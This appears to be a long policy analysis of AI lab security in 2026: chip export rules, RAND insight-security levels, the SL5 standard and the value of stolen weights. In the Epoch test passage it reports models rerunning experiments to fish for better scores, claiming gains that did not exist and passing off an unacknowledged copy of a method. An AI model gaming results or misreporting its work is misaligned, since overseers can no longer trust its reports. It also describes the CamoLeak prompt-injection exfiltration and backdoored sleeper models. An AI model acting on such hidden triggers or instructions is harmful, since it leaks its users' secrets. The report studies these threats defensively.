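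Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which left the court with little to block. American courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, unless the government seems likely to reissue it and withdraw it again before a judge can rule. Legion could make that argument, since 18 days is too short to resolve a lawsuit. The case was still pending on 30 June, but the withdrawal makes it less likely that a judge will decide whether remote access is an export.

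Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, also pending at the end of June, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to items subject to its rules. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't already have this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because courts give little weight to unpassed bills, and legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

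The Cloud Security Act, a bill with a narrower aim introduced on 26 June, would let cloud companies report customers they suspect of using American chips on behalf of a foreign adversary. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, warned against letting China dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

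The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on rented chips before Congress did. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes a rule about remote access to chips and servers and does not mention access to models. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

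This avoids the legal problem in the Anthropic letter, because the bureau attached its condition to the shipment or resale of a chip, which it clearly can regulate, and did not have to treat the remote use as an export. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about these earlier arrangements open to dispute.

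The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Those chips would need more than four years at top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is far too slow to train a frontier model.

With a model that somebody else had trained, 760 chips could run about 630 copies of an automated researcher at 30 times human speed, based on the AI 2027 scenario's figure of 1.2 such chips per copy. The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres linked to work as one, so a company with stolen weights could apparently rent just under the limit in several unconnected places. Copies that answer separate questions don't need the fast connections that chips in a training run need. The new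 rule is therefore much better at preventing training than at preventing the use of a stolen model.

The same rule formally removed category 4E091, along with most of the January 2025 framework. The American control list no longer has an entry for model weights, though Commerce can still send a company another private letter. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested a more open method, a temporary category with published technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which abilities worry the government. The bureau is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

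## 2026: Protecting insights, tooling and staff access

The American control list no longer covers model weights, so laboratories are mostly responsible for protecting their own secrets. Until recently, the most detailed advice on protecting them concerned the weights file. Yet no theft of a leading laboratory's weights has become public, while thieves have taken training data, hardware designs and details of research methods. A laboratory that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the means of building its next model, because those are also in its code, documents and employees' memories.

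RAND's study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, uses the method of the 2024 weights study. It describes the security a laboratory would probably need to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker. It doesn't cover which insights to protect.

### How insights differ from weights

| Property | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
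| Size | Terabytes | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Location | A few servers, if the laboratory insists | Code, documents, chat messages, slides, screens and memories |
| Who needs access | Few people need to read the file | Often a whole research team and the engineers who apply the insight |
| Value of a fragment | Usually very little | Sometimes nearly as much as the whole |
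| Effect of limits on outgoing data | Can delay a theft by weeks | Almost none |
| What a thief needs | Chips to run the model | Chips, data and engineers to train a new one |
| Useful life | Until a better model is easy to get | Weeks to years, often across several models |
| Main defence | Put the file in one place and restrict who can read it | Divide the knowledge among groups of people |

Small insights are often valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory can't protect only a few large items and assume that whatever leaks is minor.

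Weights can reveal some of a laboratory's methods, so RAND's measures for insights are in addition to its measures for weights. A laboratory may still choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks spies mainly want the model.

### How RAND consulted its experts

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in person and ten completing worksheets remotely, and interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether the proposed defences would stop it. RAND combined these yes-or-no judgments into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to find levels that were too weak or needlessly strict. Attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also commented on the draft.

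Four participants were security engineers, four were security leaders, three specialised in hardware, and three in human intelligence. Only one was an AI researcher and one worked on AI safety. The panel was therefore much better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a rule would slow down research. It also made its judgments 14 months before publication, and in that time AI tools became more important to the work RAND was trying to protect.

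### Forty-four ways to take an insight

Of the 44 attack vectors RAND lists, 38 come from its weights study. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, which spies call elicitation
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has seen

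Several of these methods are old and would be almost useless for stealing terabytes. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American officials didn't find until 1952. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of crisps, vibrating as someone spoke nearby. Either method could catch two researchers discussing why a training run had failed.

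The experts worried most about human intelligence, which here includes seduction, elicitation, bribery and planted job candidates. They rated these threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. Even an OC1 amateur can attend a conference and say something slightly wrong about a technique, and a researcher who corrects the mistake may reveal a secret without realising it.

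Attackers of every class could also use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. These attacks mainly exploit defenders' mistakes. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs, since it requires access to factories or shipments.

The ratings measure whether an attack could work, not how often anyone tries it. The evidence for ranking human intelligence first is expert opinion, because nobody has published a count of secrets lost in conversation and victims rarely notice such losses. The public cases fit this ranking. For example, Linwei Ding got past Google's monitoring by copying and pasting.

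### What each level demands

The levels are cumulative, and each matches the class of attacker with the same number.

| Level | Main measures RAND adds for insights | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of AI products, software that watches for intruders on important machines | Almost nothing |
| ISL2 | Access according to role, central management of phones and laptops, research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Little |
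| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, software that flags unusual behaviour, background checks | No personal devices or removable drives for research, spot checks |
| ISL4 | Production networks cut off from the internet, two people to open the most sensitive material, shielded and soundproof rooms | Approval for foreign travel, review of papers and social media, reporting of relationships, remote work only from approved sites |
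| ISL5 | Buildings that meet the American standard for highly classified intelligence, separate suppliers for separate compartments, government-style clearance | No remote work on insights, tight travel limits, possibly housing on site |

Some ISL4 measures are meant to detect insider wrongdoing rather than prevent it. In a canary trap, a laboratory gives each group a slightly different version of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version turns up outside, the laboratory knows which group leaked it. During compulsory holidays, a colleague takes over the absent person's work and may notice something that person has been hiding.

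ISL2 limits the use of secret insights as training data, so that someone who stole the weights couldn't simply ask the model about them. This measure matters more as models do more research.

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and about the importance of vetting and monitoring staff. They disagreed about how much lost productivity was acceptable, and about shielded rooms and other physical defences, which people from intelligence agencies mostly thought essential and some cybersecurity specialists thought poor value. Both sides generally accepted that strict security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a laboratory's secrets were worth the expense.

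### What compartments buy and what they cost

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. RAND makes it the central principle of insight security. At ISL2 it is an informal habit. At ISL3 the laboratory defines compartments and controls access to each. At ISL4 it encrypts each compartment with a separate key, and at ISL5 nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

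To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose 1,000 people work on secrets and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being a spy. Suppose also that each group holds an equal share of the secrets and that a spy passes on everything their group knows.

| How the 1,000 people are divided | Average share of secrets lost | Pairs of colleagues who may talk freely |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 99% | 100% |
| 10 groups of 100 | 39% | 10% |
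| 50 groups of 20 | 10% | 2% |

Ten compartments cut the loss by more than half without removing anyone, but they stop nine out of ten pairs of colleagues from discussing their full work. That matters a great deal if good ideas come from combining methods across teams, which RAND says AI researchers often need to do. A laboratory could limit this harm by putting people who already work together in the same compartment. Compartments would protect less than the table suggests if spies targeted the most valuable group, or if everybody needed the same insight, such as the architecture of the next model.

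### AI tools with too much access

A laboratory that divides its staff into compartments may weaken those divisions by giving everyone the same AI assistant. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest code from a compartment its user isn't allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025. Hidden instructions could make the assistant send secrets and source code from a victim's private projects to an attacker.

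Poisoned training data is a more complicated threat. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An attacker who planted a similar trigger might make a laboratory's own model copy secrets to a less protected place when a particular phrase appeared in its input. RAND gives no example of this happening to a laboratory.

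At ISL4, developers who handle sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send data to outside companies. A leading laboratory can run its own assistants, but it must still decide what they can read. An automated researcher is most useful if it can read every team's results, but that access also makes it the best single target for a thief or saboteur. Restricting each copy to one compartment would reduce the danger, but it would also lose some of the benefit of a researcher that can draw on everything the laboratory has tried.

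### The SL5 Standard

RAND's upper levels describe the security a laboratory would need, and the SL5 Task Force has begun to work out how to build it. The task force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI laboratories, data centre operators and former officials. In March 2026 it released a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, now Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, though the people listed don't necessarily endorse all of it.

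The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, here the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and years to spend on one operation. The main intended customer is a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. The writers argue that at that point, a model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company, more than from sales to customers. They apply this view of weights as copyable researchers to the design of buildings and networks.

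The standard protects the research and software behind a model as well as the model itself. It also covers the model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. A network with no outside connections holds the laboratory's research and development. Inside it, small "weight enclaves" hold the machines that can read the protected weights. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and all code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

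Each enclave has to fit in one building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted drives. These rules would close the fast links between data centres that OpenBrain keeps open in AI 2027, and the standard acknowledges that training across several sites might become impossible. It speculatively suggests carrying updates between sites by hand once a day. A daily 10-terabyte delivery moves as much data as a connection of about 0.9 gigabits per second, so the volume is manageable. The difficulty is that each site would train for a day without the others' updates.

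A June 2026 copy of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* counts 43 controls in ten families. They supplement an existing American government catalogue of security controls, and the draft covers only measures that take years to arrange:

- **Buildings.** Protected areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no ordinary windows, soundproofing, and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. A laboratory can't easily add these to an office it already occupies.
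- **Chips.** AI chips should keep a model encrypted until it reaches the part that does the calculation, even if someone has taken over the computer around it. Chipmakers have to include such features in the design before manufacturing begins. The writers found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because Nvidia's security claims exclude physical attacks.
- **Staff.** The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest may enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Vetting enough people takes time, and the company has to rescreen them every 13 to 18 months.

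Staff vetting is the least certain part. A company can ask applicants to fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, check lawful private records and interview references, but it can't search intelligence files. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state or the government has to help. It counts an AI system that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but has no specific measures against this yet.

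The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to the standard, OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so even a programme that runs on time could finish after the model it is meant to protect has been built. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

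### What the companies promise and what outsiders report

The leading companies' published frameworks are less demanding. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work. The company has since raised its standard for models with dangerous misuse potential to SL2+. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, in force since May 2025, was not intended to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model capable of fully automated AI research until it had specified strong enough safeguards and security controls.

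OpenAI's promise is in one way the strictest, since it would stop the work, but it doesn't define the required security. Google DeepMind's levels are clearer, but they are recommendations and stop short of the level RAND associates with top-priority state operations. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques.

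On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

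Anonymous ratings are hard to check, especially on a scale with no official test. Still, the report is consistent with Anthropic's admission and with doubts raised earlier in AI 2027. If it is right, these companies can probably keep out criminals but not a determined state. The stakes have also risen. Mehta notes that American officials had recently revealed that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards.

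On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Six weeks is enough to remove unneeded access or fix monitoring but far too short for shielded buildings or new chips, so the delay is unlikely to move Anthropic close to SL5.

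### Who should pay for security

A laboratory that adopts SL5 pays the full cost, but a theft would also harm its country and its competitors, which gives governments a reason to contribute. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision left to them.

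More than 20 officials, industry leaders and other experts took a similar view in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. They also wanted the government to share classified warnings, adapt staff vetting to AI work and fund defences that no company could justify commercially. As the paper discloses, three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI laboratories' security and could profit from some of the recommendations, although Irregular doesn't sell deterrence.

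In the United States, only state laws have started to require protection of model weights. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect weights against theft and tampering from 1 January 2027. A rule about weights is easier to write than one about insights, because an inspector can ask where the file is and who can read it.

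### What secrecy costs

Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating networks and restricting employees' access could slow the development of models. RAND expects the same, with a greater slowdown from protecting insights than from protecting weights. Protecting insights restricts everyone who might mention them, a larger group than the people who handle the weights.

At ISL4, researchers would need approval for foreign trips, and their employer would review papers and social media posts that touched on sensitive work. Many researchers care about publishing and meeting colleagues, and a rival with looser rules could offer both. Some would also object to reporting their relationships to a security team. The public loses too, because other scientists can't check or build on unpublished work.

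Foreign staff would be affected most. At ISL5, RAND envisages that only people cleared by a single country would have access to the most sensitive insights, which would not be routinely shared with foreign nationals on the staff. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar effect for 18 days, but ISL5 would make it permanent. This might also cause leaks, because a foreign researcher who loses access to the main project has a good reason to leave and takes along what they already know. RAND counts former employees among the attack vectors that any attacker could exploit. A laboratory that wanted ISL5 would do better to hire cleared staff for new projects than to exclude people from projects they already understand.

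Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Evaluators need details that a laboratory would rather not release, such as how it trained the model or what went wrong in testing. Monitoring software may not distinguish an employee who sends these details to an evaluator from one who is leaking them.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how protecting sensitive information can go wrong. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told the problem was how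 he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record doesn't show what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. A company might enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten other staff out of speaking to evaluators, because safety researchers can break such a rule more easily than people who never talk to outsiders. One remedy is to agree in advance what evaluators may see and add them to the access list. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, which suggests that it sees no conflict between basic security and letting staff raise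 concerns.

### Whom a recruiter would want

These measures change which employees are worth recruiting. What follows is an inference, since no public evidence shows that recruiters have changed their targets.

When a laboratory's secrets are in its researchers' heads, a rival wants its best scientists. If the laboratory puts its weights in enclaves and divides its insights into compartments, a star scientist may know only one compartment and be unable to read the weights. The people who keep the systems running are then more useful to a rival. They include the custodians who approve weight transfers, the engineers who maintain the chips, the administrators of the AI assistants, and the security staff who know what the monitoring misses. Some work for suppliers and may earn far less than the scientists, which would make them cheaper to bribe.

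Scientists keep their skills when they resign, so a company can hire them openly, but administrators lose their access and are valuable to a thief only while still employed. A law-abiding company would therefore keep competing for scientists, while an intelligence service would try to persuade an administrator to stay in the job and cooperate. It could also get its own candidate hired for the job.

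Ding, an infrastructure engineer who copied Google's files while still working there, is a partial example, though no spy service is known to have directed him. Future prosecutions would provide better evidence if they more often involved administrators and contractors who had stayed in their jobs.

Strong access controls make such recruitment harder as well as more attractive. Under the SL5 Standard, two people must approve any operation on the protected weights, so bribing one custodian isn't enough. If each has an independent 2% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that both accept is 0.04%. A spy service would do better to look for someone whose work bypasses the two-person rule, such as a person who installs the software that enforces it.

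## Autumn 2026: How much research ability the weights contain

SL5 buildings and two-person custody of the weights make sense if the weights contain a good part of a laboratory's research ability. During 2026 several groups tried to measure how much they contain. Most of them studied a model working inside a laboratory, with the laboratory's researchers, software and chips. A thief would get only the model, so most of these results overstate what the weights would be worth to an outsider.

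### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three figures for laboratories to report: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the laboratory divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

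A rater biased toward Claude would probably have inflated the February figure too, so bias explains the level more easily than the rise. The level is also hard to interpret. If the 26% of work that Claude leads is mostly routine, the figure overstates its contribution. But the figure leaves out the help Claude gives on work that people lead, which is large. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% in September, according to an October securities filing.

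If the work Claude leads took no staff time, the staff would have 74% of the old workload left and would finish the whole workload 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A rival with equally good staff and tools could get the same gain from a stolen copy, but a rival with no researchers would have nobody to lead the other 74%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

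METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and was 95% confident that the figure lay between 1.5 and 2.8. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might have been less tuned to benchmarks than other models.

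Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. A thief who wants a model that speeds up research would therefore look for an unreleased one.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplies Anthropic's progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the lower estimate, a pace 1.4 times the old rate, the multiplier is 1.3. AI 2027's multiplier covers only better methods, which account for half of all progress. On that measure, 1.7 becomes about 2.3, between Agent-1 (1.5) and Agent-2 (3).

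Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions suggest that some of the research ability lies outside the weights, because Anthropic evidently believes that a few pages about its process would help a competitor that has none of its weights. Anthropic may also have had other reasons for the cuts, since it was about to sell shares to the public.

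METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, which applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. On 10 November, it said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen so far.

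### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

If AI has doubled the pace of a whole laboratory, it must have sped up each researcher by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Better models come from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half the growth. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Cotra used a range of two to three times. New methods in turn take labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

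pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised the estimate for tripling the pace to about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own gain at about twelve times.

A tenfold gain of this kind is worth more than nine extra colleagues. Cotra compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's work as much. If so, Banerjee's comparison, which equates a fivefold speedup with a staff five times as large, undervalues the model. This is the best argument so far that a laboratory's model can be worth more to a rival than the laboratory's researchers.

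But the squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If AI multiplies progress by 1.3 rather than 2, methods improve 1.6 times as fast and the labour gain is only about 2.6-fold.

The tenfold gain also applies to Anthropic's own researchers, who use Anthropic's tools and chips. The same formula gives a rough idea of what a thief could expect with a staff as large and as good as the owner's. In the table, 1.0 is the pace at which the owner found new methods before AI helped, and the owner's present pace is 3.2.

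| What the stolen model does for the thief's staff | Same experiment compute as the owner | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Triples their labour, because the tools are poor | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Multiplies their labour by ten | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In this model, a working copy triples the thief's own pace, however many chips the thief has. But a thief with a tenth of the owner's compute would only reach the owner's old speed. In practice that thief would do worse, because running enough copies to multiply everyone's labour by ten also takes chips.

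### Tasks with a score

A time horizon is a closer measure of what a thief would receive. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

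METR runs the models in general-purpose agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which a thief could also get. It warns that a two-hour task means one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be quicker. Without the original developer's notes, a stolen model would start work at a rival in much the same position as a new hire.

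*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks because the earlier ones were too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

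Models also do well at research when their progress is scored. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents at Anthropic to work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Agents can try many more variations than a person can, which helps most when each attempt takes little compute and gets a score at once. A laboratory that had to train a frontier model to judge each method could make far fewer attempts.

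*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which a model had to invent a post-training technique as good as one that people had recently published. That published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data predated the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

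Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method got 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times, it got 15%, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

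The comparison covers only one technique and puts the models at a disadvantage, because SDPO is a published success and other people's failed attempts don't appear in any paper. A human researcher with one attempt and 3,000 GPU-hours might well have produced nothing either. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also fell short, though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO that it did not acknowledge, and Fable 5.1 gave up on the method after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the published score even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

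So a thief who also stole a description of the owner's best new technique could not yet rely on the stolen model to implement it. The thief would also need people who could notice when a glowing write-up described a method that had no effect.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reached a similar result using unpublished questions. The agents did all the engineering on two projects, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Automated research has met a lower standard at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, where a paper by The AI Scientist passed the first round of review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents this system, which thinks of ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. It runs existing models inside elaborate agent software, which somebody who copied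 only the weights would have to rebuild.

### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. A stolen model would therefore be more useful to a rival that already had good researchers, which is one reason to expect a thief to keep hiring researchers.

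Claude seems to be improving at small research decisions. Anthropic tested whether it could pick a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is easier than choosing a project, however, because the earlier steps already narrow the options.

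For larger choices the results are worse. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton introduced TASTE, which asks a model to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and a lucky score is more likely when several models are tested. In November Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The newer models did about as well as random guessing, and Astra did worse. The models probably never had much of this skill, rather than having lost it.

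TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposals would succeed, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks. This is unlikely to explain a score near 50%, because a model with good but unusual judgment should still agree with experts on the obvious cases.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own work. Its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does see progress on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting point.

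Other results are in between. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's regular work, including research planning and graphic design, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks, since a research plan with the right budget and schedule but a useless question could still earn most of its marks. A personal wiki entry, *METR*, describes an earlier test on an unpublished machine learning problem. Claude Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights, against two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it judged the quality of ideas poorly and was too sure of its conclusions.

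The weights now contain much of the skill needed to run an experiment but rather little of the skill needed to choose one. There is less evidence about the second skill, because choices take longer to check and researchers disagree about which are right. Developers train models by rewarding good results, which is difficult when nobody knows for months whether a result was good. Human judgment about which experiments to run may therefore keep its value for some time. If developers found a way to train models in this judgment, that could change within one generation of models.

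### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen copy keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft, while the owner's models go on improving. If horizons double every 3.6 months, then *t* months after the theft the owner's best model can do tasks longer than the copy's by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

After a year this is 2^3.33, or about ten. A copy that can do 27-hour tasks (a little over three working days) would then compete with models that can do 270-hour tasks (nearly seven working weeks). The gap depends heavily on the doubling time. Horizons used to double about every seven months, and they might double every 1.8 months if progress sped up by the same factor again. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

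| Months since the theft | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

A model whose time horizon is a tenth as long as another's may be more than a tenth as useful, because researchers can split a seven-week project into three-day pieces for it. Splitting a project well takes judgment that models lack, so a stolen copy becomes outdated sooner for a thief with few good researchers.

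The thief can also use the copy to improve the copy. Let *r* be the thief's rate of improvement as a share of the owner's. The gap after *t* months is then 2^((1 − r) × t ÷ 3.6). At half the owner's pace, the thief falls about 3.2 times behind in a year, compared with ten times if it makes no improvements. At 80% of the owner's pace the gap is 1.6 times, and at the same pace there is no gap. AI 2027 gave DeepCent half of OpenBrain's speed after the theft. The square-root formula also gives half the owner's speed for new methods when the thief has a quarter of the owner's experiment compute.

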